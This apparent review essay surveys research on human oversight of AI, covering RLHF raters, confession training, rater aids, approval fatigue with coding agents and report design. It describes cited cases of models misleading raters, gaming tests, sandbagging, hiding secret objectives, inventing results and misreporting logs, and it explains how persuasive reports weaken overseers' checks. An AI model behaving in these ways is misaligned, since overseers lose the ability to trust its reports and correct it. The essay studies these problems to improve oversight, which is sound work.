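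This is a serious criticism, but the replication covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters. Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team defended the missing information as realistic, because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna's team replies that those judges had other help and that the 2024 paper doesn't mention the restriction.

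Wen and colleagues' ratings still show that people can become worse at judging a model after it is trained with RLHF. But the experiment is better evidence for Lang and colleagues' theory than for the claim that RLHF usually has this effect. The reward models in the question task measured only part of what mattered, and training improved that part.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed products trained on user feedback. Users may be easier to please than paid raters. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which flattering models endorsed users more often than other people did, yet users preferred and trusted them. They warn that if using AI weakens people's judgement, their feedback will get worse and later training will reinforce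 the problem.

### Rewarding the report separately from the answer

If the problem is that the same text serves as both a model's work and its report on that work, developers can ask for a second text and reward it differently. Researchers at OpenAI train models to write a *confession* after an answer. The confession lists the objectives the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that another model judges the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for admitting it.

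The judge of the confession can also make mistakes, so a model might learn to deny everything. Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be easier. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so it is more likely to be rewarded for cheating. A false denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But a model that has tricked the tests can simply show how it did so. If the judge accepts such an admission, say, 90% of the time, the average reward is 0.9 for admitting the trick and 0.5 for denying it.

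This argument is convincing for deliberate cheating. It is less convincing when a model has misunderstood the task, because the model then has no trick to report. The researchers found that models more often failed to confess when they were confused than when they had misbehaved intentionally.

One experiment tested the idea with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences that alternated between exactly 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its real length. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Once the model had confessed which sentence was miscounted, even this judge could verify it.

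In tests unlike the training tasks, confession training made models more likely to state that their bad behaviour had violated an objective, and less likely to say only that they were unsure. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, in this case to avoid a score that would prevent its deployment. In most of the failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but an overseer would most need to know the reason. They also warn that a model may answer its developers' questions but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

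In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, without using a reward, to admit mistakes. In each of 770 short training conversations, the model answered a school-level question and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. Half of the answers were correct. The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a second objective, such as booking only one airline's flights despite the higher price, and told it to keep that objective confidential.

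Before this training, the model always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards it almost always admitted to having one, and when it had none, it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases. Questioning also revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. The training did not make the model less likely to pursue the objective, so the admissions helped only if somebody asked and then acted on the answer. The secret objectives came from written instructions, and it is less certain that a model could describe an aim it had picked up during training.

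In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to raise an alert when they covertly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, this reduced the rate of undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%.

Asking a model for a separate report may achieve much less if the model isn't trained to be honest in it. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model prompted to give a structured record alongside its answer repeated the answer's account in the record. The study is a single case and doesn't rule out better results with other prompts.

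Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) measured how often models admitted to traits they hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. On four traits, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct made false admissions in 17.5–20% of its answers, compared with 0–2.5% for two Qwen models.

As with requests in the oversight games, an overseer learns less from a confession if the model often makes false ones, especially when real misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers contain a concealed error, and the model confesses to 19 of them. If it confesses falsely in 20% of the other answers, only 9% of its confessions are true, compared with 66% if the false confession rate is 1%. An overseer who finds that most confessions are false will probably stop reading them carefully.

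Training a model to confess may change how it does its ordinary work, because the same network does both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the part trained to report honestly in an add-on that is off while the model writes its main answer. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in sharing the network, because the model then has access to the internal processing behind its answer when it confesses.

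Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. However, OpenAI cautioned in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that monitoring this reasoning could miss misbehaviour under adversarial conditions, although it based this mainly on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

### Helping raters to check

Even with better reports, training still needs good ratings. In Lang and colleagues' terms, a rater who gets help with checking sees more of what happened, so training rewards the model less for merely looking good. The help might be a critique of the answer, a search for evidence, or two models arguing for opposite conclusions.

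Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured several kinds of help for raters at Google DeepMind who judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. On 1,918 sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes 80.6% and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the majority votes 71.3%. Using the majority votes for those sentences and the fact-checker for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

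The researchers then showed new groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's work on the difficult sentences. Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with selected quotations, shown without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict, raised accuracy to 73.3%. This was the only one of the nine kinds of help that made a statistically significant difference. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, raters with the evidence did no worse than raters without help.

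Also showing raters the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped them more when it was right, raising their accuracy to 86%, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Ghai and colleagues suspected this same anchoring in their income task, which had much smaller groups. Showing raters two opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed their accuracy, perhaps because they ignored the arguments.

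When people were shown evidence for the difficult sentences, they and the fact-checker together reached 91.3% accuracy, two percentage points more than without evidence (p = 0.001). Some of this gain may have come from practice, because the comparison group did its ratings in the first round of the study, while the raters with evidence were drawn from the same pool later and many could have taken part before. In a further round, raters without help scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. In that round, evidence made no significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing raters the fact-checker's verdict, reasoning and confidence score made them less accurate than giving them no help (p = 0.004).

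Results for critiques are also mixed. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticises code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. If adding a person doesn't improve the critiques, there needs to be another reason to involve one. Jain and colleagues suggest that people should still check for sabotage by the AI raters and decide what counts as good in new situations.

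Giving every rater the same critique can also make their errors more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small feasibility study in which four people used the same AI-written critique to rate a research paper. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A study of one paper can't show that the critique caused the agreement, but such an effect would matter for RLHF. Majority votes beat individual raters in Jain and colleagues' study because different people made different mistakes. If a critique leads all the raters to miss the same error, adding raters won't catch it, and the reward model will learn to score the error as acceptable.

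## People approving the steps of AI agents

People who supervise an AI agent often have to make decisions while it is still working, unlike raters, who judge a language model's finished answer. Coding agents edit files and run commands, while computer-use agents click and type in a web browser. The agent typically shows a plan, keeps a running record of its steps and asks permission for some actions. The person can edit the plan, approve or refuse a request, interrupt the agent, or let it run. The plan, the record and the requests are self-reports, and people who don't inspect the files or watch the browser have little other information about what the agent is doing.

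According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests show the raw command on a single line. Some agents, such as Devin, ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each step, and others ask whether to allow an action without giving any context. To reduce the number of requests, a product may let people choose "always allow", or skip requests for anything the agent does inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. But "always allow" gradually widens what the agent can do unchecked, and a sandbox protects people only if they have set it up correctly.

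### From a plan to a final answer

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to supervise Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. One task shows how these self-reports shape a person's decisions. The agent had to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits.

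1. **Plan.** The agent lists the steps it proposes, and the user can edit them, for example by telling it to use only the official website. If the plan doesn't mention that ticket prices vary by day, the user has no reason to say which days the family would go.
2. **Questions.** The agent may ask about something the user left out. Washington residents pay different prices, but the agent usually assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two of the twelve participants noticed, one because the agent raised the subject and the other because they happened to be watching.
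3. **Running record.** The agent describes each action and stores screenshots, and the user decides whether to step in. One participant saw that the agent was not on the official website, but decided to trust it anyway.
4. **Permission.** Looking up prices doesn't require approval. If the user had asked the agent to buy the passes, it would have stopped before paying, when earlier mistakes might already have affected what was in the basket.
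5. **Final answer.** The agent summarises its result, and the user accepts it, checks it or asks for changes. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find. If it guessed $5 too high for one child, the saving over four visits would come out $20 too high.

Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. Three of the six people whose agent had estimated the youth price noticed the estimate, but none of them found the correct answer. Three participants realised that prices changed from day to day, and each then wanted a different calculation. The agent could not have chosen the right calculation from the original request, because the users did not decide what they wanted until they saw the options.

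The participants all worked at a large technology firm and supervised this task alongside two others. Five of ten attempts to collect recipes from a website went wrong, as did one of nine attempts to order a pizza. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the basket when there were only two, and the participant believed the log.

### What people preferred and what helped them

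Many participants found the full record long and repetitive. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore tested three kinds of summary with twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study. Participants saw a finished task and had to decide whether the answer was correct. The *Flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. The *Citation* summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The *Specification* listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions behind it. Participants always had access to the full record.

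| Record | Accuracy on wrong / right answers | Average time | Preference | Perceived help with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% / 92% | 391 seconds | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Citation | 52% / 83% | 390 seconds | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| Specification | 65% / 100% | 525 seconds | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Full record | not tested alone | – | 3.00 | 2.00 |

The last two columns give average ranks, where 1 is best. People liked the full record least but thought it helped them most with checking. The experiment can't show whether they were right, because nobody worked with the full record alone. Among the summaries, the Specification had the best results and ranks, but people took longest with it.

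The differences in accuracy are uncertain. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, and each summary came with its own three tasks, so some of the difference may reflect easier tasks. Still, people's comments suggest why the Flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show sensible steps even if the agent carried out one of them badly.

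The researchers then combined the Specification with the full record and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement could have a green tick just because the agent had recorded it as met.

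With the new interface, accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers. People who caught an error did so faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but the confidence interval for that effect includes zero.

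Their confidence changed in a more worrying way:

| Average confidence, out of 7 | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| When accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| When accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the original interface, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and could have used that doubt to decide what to check again. With the new interface, they felt about equally sure in both cases. The evidence is thin: there were 11 wrong acceptances with each interface, the 95% interval for the increase only just excludes zero, and the analysis treats the judgements as independent although the same twelve people made them. But the result is a good reason not to measure an interface by how confident its users feel. Participants liked the requirements, assumptions and links, but these features did not help them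 catch more errors.

These people's only job was to check, and they could use the browser to repeat the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

### When the plan stands in for the work

Developers have more expertise than people who use agents to compare prices, but they also use agents' self-reports to avoid detailed checks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 experienced developers, twelve of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, drafted plans with it and reviewed the finished code. They rarely watched it work, probably because they usually gave it small tasks.

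The researchers found that developers reviewing an agent's work relied heavily on the plan, treating it as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent had done. One said he looked only at the plan and the outcome and didn't care what happened in between. A plan is much shorter than the code, and a developer who helped write the plan already understands it. But agents don't always keep to their plans. Another participant described an agent that made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere in the project.

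Passing tests played a similar role. Developers found test results easier to read than code, though several recognised that relying on them works only if the tests are good. If the agent also writes the tests, it can make the same mistaken assumption in the code and the tests, and the code will pass. Developers also trusted agents more in areas unfamiliar to the developers themselves, where they were least able to check the work. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

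One developer, however, read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on him to know how the code worked. Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues show how developers save effort, but the researchers did not count the errors that developers missed when they took shortcuts.

Reviewing an agent's code also becomes harder as developers write less of it themselves. One developer who only wanted to change a font size spent a long time working out the agent's code. Each correction adds work, because the agent may change other parts of the code while fixing the one the developer mentioned.

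### Approval fatigue

By default, Claude Code requires users' approval to run commands or modify files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. The company warns of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and now offers automatic review instead.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading the requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and two users each approve 93% of them. The careful user refuses all 20 harmful requests, along with 50 harmless ones for other reasons, such as preferring a different approach. The careless user refuses 70 at random and on average lets about 19 of the 20 harmful actions through.

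For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

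Results look worse in a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), where only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully and 13 used "always allow" just to get rid of them. Salerno and colleagues point out that a product that treats repeated approval as a stable preference may be recording fatigue instead.

In an experiment by Yan, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent went too far. But letting people write rules in advance blocked fewer of these actions than asking them about each one or leaving the review to a model. Most of their rules required the agent to ask for approval, so people were again deciding case by case, which is how they had been approving too much.

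*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had allowed actions without review, and in 31 the approval request lacked the information users needed to make an informed decision. These figures show how damage happens, but not how much riskier automatic approval is, because the reports cover only sessions in which files were damaged.

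### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed usage data from Claude Code and other products that use Anthropic's models. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more. A *turn* starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Anthropic sees this as a sign of active monitoring, in which people stop approving each action and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder reported the same figures under a heading that says experienced users don't intervene much more often.

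Trust in the agent could be well founded, since people should need to step in less if it makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Anthropic treats both a rise in interruptions among customers and a fall in interventions among staff as good news, so neither trend alone can show that the trust is justified. The staff figures do include a measure of success, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

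The rise in interruptions among customers could also happen without anyone paying closer attention. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, but once they turn on automatic approval, they can stop it only by interrupting. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's default settings push new users towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions have also chosen to keep using the tool, and they may have worked differently from the start.

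Counting interruptions per turn can also hide a decline in interruptions per action. Suppose a new user's turns contain 10 actions on average and an experienced user's contain 30. If the new user interrupts 5% of turns, that is one interruption for every 200 actions. If the experienced user interrupts 9% of turns, that is one for about every 333 actions.

People interrupt for many reasons besides catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% figure also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to give context or corrections in about 3% of turns. Researchers can't use Anthropic's data to tell well-founded trust from declining attention, because the data don't include how many errors the agent made or how many of them users caught.

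Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification, more often than users interrupt it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time, and to get approval or confirmation 11% of the time. Anthropic takes the increase on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. As in the oversight games, a person can infer less from a question the more often the agent asks when nothing is wrong.

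In the data from other products, people were less involved in harder tasks. They had some involvement in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool) on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

### Does supervising agents weaken the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people become worse at supervising agents by doing it, and that training could then make the problem worse. Their argument has four steps:

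1. People who rely on automation lose skill and attention.
2. They then approve plans and actions that they should have questioned.
3. Developers treat these approvals as evidence of success when they train or evaluate agents.
4. Agents become better at winning approval from inattentive people, for example with confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which weakens oversight further.

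There is direct evidence of skill loss in other kinds of work. In 1983, Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The brain measurements provide little evidence about whether someone would notice a dangerous command. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week, according to a later Anthropic report, which is enough use for skill loss to be a concern.

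The evidence that people who supervise agents lose skill comes mainly from their own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. The evidence that supervisors become less attentive is somewhat better, because many people in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful.

Direct evidence, including Yan's experiment, shows that people approve things they should have questioned, but it is an inference that they do so because they have lost skill. Participants in the final Magentic-UI study missed 11 of 24 wrong answers in an hour-long session, which is hardly enough time for their skills to decline. Long records and tempting summaries were enough to make them miss these errors. To link the first two steps of the argument, researchers would need to follow the same people for months and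 test whether they miss more errors as they use agents more.

The third step depends on developers using clicks on permission requests as training data. Developers do train language models on human ratings. Mitchell and colleagues note that companies often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove, but don't show that any developer trains agents on these clicks. A similar effect could arise without such training if a company tested two versions of an agent and released the one whose plans people accepted more often.

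Evidence for the fourth step comes from language models that answer questions. Wen and colleagues showed that training on a flawed measure of quality can make wrong answers more convincing. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures by inventing results or files. Neither finding shows that tired overseers have trained agents to write smoother plans, and Mitchell and colleagues call the complete cycle a "potential" feedback loop.

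A calculation with invented numbers shows when such a loop could start. An agent can present either a detailed plan or a smooth one that leaves out a risk, and overseers approve them at these rates:

| | Alert overseers | Tired overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan | 80% | 70% |
| Smooth plan | 60% | 95% |

If alert people make all the decisions, the detailed plan gets more approvals, so training on approvals favours it. The smooth plan gets more approvals once tired people make more than about 44% of the decisions. If smooth plans then make people less attentive, that share rises and the smooth plan's advantage grows. A little fatigue doesn't have to start this loop, and developers could prevent it by rewarding the agent for something other than approval, such as whether its work was correct.

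### Selective intervention

One objection to this argument is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents are harder to adapt to. People using a search engine evaluate the pages it returns, but people overseeing an agent have to authorise its actions and keep track of a plan with many steps while the agent carries it out. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. That is a fair concern, but improving agents may also make fewer mistakes, so faster progress doesn't necessarily leave more errors uncaught.

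Anthropic suggests that experienced people stop approving every step and instead be ready to intervene when it matters. It argues against rules that require approval for each action, because they would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. The oversight games partly support this view, since a tired reviewer may catch fewer bad actions when the agent asks about every action.

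Salerno and colleagues' survey suggests that many people already oversee agents selectively. About 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 52% said they check the result after the agent finishes. About 77% look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Someone who approves routine requests without reading them may still be careful about the dangerous ones.

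Software suits this approach because people can test code and compare versions before releasing it. Anthropic accepts that the change may be slower, or take a different form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. It estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, so people can often undo a mistake if they find it.

Selective intervention works only if people can tell which actions deserve attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, unlike a request to delete a folder, but the script it runs could contain any code, including code that deletes the same folder.

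## Designing reports so that oversight stays effective

A better report might help a reviewer notice that `python3 setup.py` could delete a folder, or it might only make the reviewer more comfortable approving the command. Designers can't tell these effects apart by measuring only how often people make the right decision.

### Measuring what an overseer catches

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces the risks a system would otherwise pose. They treat the search for wrong or unfair outputs as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory deals with decisions made on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint shadow on a scan is a tumour. For someone overseeing an agent, the "signal" is a harmful action, and each decision has one of four results:

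- **Hit:** the overseer objects to a harmful action.
- **Miss:** the overseer lets a harmful action through.
- **False alarm:** the overseer objects to a harmless action.
- **Correct rejection:** the overseer lets a harmless action through. (What the overseer rejects is the idea that the action is harmful.)

The theory supposes that each action arouses some amount of suspicion. Harmless actions average 0 on this scale and harmful ones average more, but both vary, with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap. The overseer objects when suspicion passes a *threshold*. The distance between the two averages is the overseer's *sensitivity*, written d′, which measures how well they can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Both numbers follow from the hit and false alarm rates:

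d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

threshold = −z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

Suppose a person reviews 1,000 of an agent's actions, 20 of them harmful. A designer then rewrites the agent's reports to be more persuasive, and the same person reviews another 1,000 actions, also with 20 harmful ones.

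| | Original reports | Persuasive reports |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Harmless actions objected to | 98 of 980 (10%) | about 20 of 980 (2%) |
| Correct decisions | 89.8% | 97.0% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Threshold | 1.3 | 2.1 |

With the persuasive reports, the person makes more correct decisions but misses 10 harmful actions instead of 4. Someone who approved everything would be correct even more often, 98.0% of the time, but would catch none of the harmful actions. The person's ability to tell good actions from bad has barely changed, but they now need more suspicion before they object.

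A higher threshold can be the right choice. The persuasive reports prevent about 78 false alarms but let through 6 more harmful actions, which is worthwhile if a missed harm is less than 13 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true when the harm is a badly formatted file, but probably not when it is a deleted one. In this example, however, the change in wording raised the threshold without anyone weighing missed harms against false alarms.

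An overseer with low sensitivity needs better information or more expertise. If a report raised their sensitivity to 3 and their false alarm rate stayed at 10%, they would catch about 19 of the 20 harmful actions. An overseer whose threshold is too high may already have enough information, but needs reports that are less reassuring or a better reason to object.

### What to report

In 2014, Chen and colleagues proposed a model of what an agent should tell the person working with it. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) sets out its three levels:

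1. The agent's current state, goals, intentions and plans.
2. Its reasoning, including the constraints it has taken into account.
3. What it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain these predictions are.

Suppose an agent chooses a route for a convoy after considering three constraints. An operator who sees only the route (level 1) may find it acceptable. If the agent also lists the constraints (level 2), an operator who knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters can tell the agent to ignore it. A predicted arrival time (level 3) lets the operator object before the convoy is late.

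Researchers first tested the model on people controlling unmanned vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had an agent recommend a main plan and a backup for each mission. Operators performed better and trusted the agent more as it revealed more levels, and their workload did not increase. In another experiment from that period, Helldin and colleagues also found that people performed better when they saw how accurate and uncertain a system's sensors were, but they took longer to decide and had a heavier workload.

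The 2018 article also describes an experiment with a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. People understood its reasoning and predicted its next state better when its display covered all three levels than when it covered only the first two. Adding the robot's uncertainty to the display brought no further benefit. But people who understand a robot better don't necessarily correct it better, as with Yuan and colleagues' scouts.

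Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) ran a later set of experiments, reported in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, in which students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 150 missions. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was wrong 20% of the time. The simpler display showed how much weight the program gave to fuel, travel time and the risk of discovery. The detailed display also showed how the program had scored each vehicle, including which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. When the program overlooked rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, so a careful student could find the mistake.

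In the first experiment, with 73 students, the detailed display raised the share of correct recommendations that people accepted from 88% to 92%, so false alarms fell from 12% to 8%. But people did not reject significantly more of the wrong recommendations, and they became more inclined to agree with the program overall. A second experiment, with 88 students, also found that the detailed display helped people accept good advice but not reject bad advice.

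Neither experiment found a significant overall gain in sensitivity. Tatasciore and colleagues then combined the two with four of their earlier experiments on similar tasks. Across all six, the detailed display improved sensitivity, speed and trust and reduced workload, but did not help people reject wrong advice. Some of the extra information was evidently useful, but people's stronger tendency to agree cancelled out its benefit for catching errors, leaving only the benefit for accepting good advice. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study of a web-browsing agent, people likewise rejected fewer right answers but caught no more wrong ones.

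Fewer false alarms help someone who has to choose a vehicle quickly, but the same result is disappointing if the report is supposed to prevent accidents. An average accuracy score would not show this shortcoming.

More detail can also encourage people to stop checking. RoboLeader, an agent described in the 2018 article, helped an operator manage a team of robots. At high levels of autonomy, it led people into *automation bias*, accepting a system's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. In one later experiment, people became less complacent when they could see the agent's reasons, but this benefit disappeared when extra information made the situation ambiguous. In a second experiment, in which people knew more about the task, seeing the reasons had little effect. An agent's reasons may therefore help most when they answer a question the overseer has.

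### When to report it

An overseer who forms an opinion before seeing the agent's can compare the two. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* by asking 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing ingredients. In one version, participants answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In another they had to click to see the suggestion, and in a third they had to wait for it. The researchers call these obstacles *cognitive forcing functions* because they are meant to make people think before accepting an answer.

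Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people only the AI's suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose among them by user satisfaction would tend to reject the ones that worked best. The benefits were also larger for people who enjoy demanding thought, so even the best designs might do less for the people who most need help.

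Research on medical images offers some support for letting people request a computer's opinion. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants raised fewer false alarms when they used the computer's marks interactively than when the marks appeared automatically. Wrong marks produced extra false alarms in both conditions. But the experiment was small, and a lower false alarm rate alone doesn't show whether people got better at finding cancers.

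Leaving the choice entirely to the overseer has worked less well. In a third condition of Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments, students could choose for each mission whether to see the detailed display. They chose it on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared at once and didn't clutter the screen. They asked for it more often on missions they thought were difficult, but not when a mistake would reduce their bonus by more. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. In the first experiment they also reported a heavier workload, perhaps because they had an extra decision to make on each mission.

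People seem to ask for more information when a task feels hard, but overseers also need it when a task feels easy and the consequences are serious. If an agent can delete files or spend money, a designer could show overseers the relevant evidence automatically before those actions and leave it optional for others.

Asking people to judge first also takes time. If it takes 30 seconds to decide what an agent should do next, 1,000 actions will take more than eight hours. Restricting the requirement to 50 consequential actions cuts this to 25 minutes, but the designer then has to choose those 50 correctly. Glickman and Sharot found that people who judge first still gradually learn a model's bias.

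Overseers can get some useful information before the work starts. *Check the box!*, an article on AI in hiring, describes earlier research in which people who had encountered a system's errors during training checked its recommendations more often afterwards. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people validated information extracted by an AI system. What they learned beforehand and how the information looked during the task both affected how well they found errors.

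### Reports that make checking cheaper

Even an overseer who sees the right information at the right time may decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Two well-known sets of experiments reached different conclusions about explanations, and the effort of checking may account for much of the difference.

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people three sets of questions that they and an AI could answer about equally well. People judged the tone of reviews and solved problems from a law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explaining the AI's answers did not increase this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

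Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that people sensibly ignore an explanation when checking it takes as much effort as solving the problem. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes for which a simulated AI suggested an exit. Their over-reliance on the AI depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money a correct answer earned. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion easy to verify, people relied less on wrong suggestions.

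A simplified version of this reasoning shows what a report can change. Checking is worthwhile if

p × r × L > C

where *p* is the chance that the agent is wrong, *r* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from accepting it and C is the cost of checking. Suppose an agent is wrong 5% of the time, a check reveals 80% of errors, and each accepted error wastes an hour. A check then saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes on average. If checking means repeating ten minutes of work, a busy person will skip it. If the report links each claim to the sentence or file that supports it, and checking takes one minute, it becomes worthwhile.

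A persuasive report instead lowers the overseer's estimate of *p*, the chance that the agent is wrong. If the overseer comes to believe that the agent is wrong only 1% of the time, a check seems to save less than 30 seconds on average, so they skip even the one-minute check. The agent still makes as many mistakes as before. Designers can therefore ask whether each feature of a report makes checking easier or only makes it seem less necessary.

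This fits Jain and colleagues' main result, that their raters gained from quoted evidence but not from the fact-checker's verdict. But links to evidence aren't sufficient, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final interface showed. A link that leads only to the agent's own claim that it met a requirement is easy to follow but almost useless as a check.

In the maze experiments, anyone could verify that a path led out of the maze, but many real tasks are harder to check. No quick test will establish that a business plan is sound or that a program has no security flaws. For such work, a report can at least separate the parts that someone can verify from those that depend on the agent's judgement.

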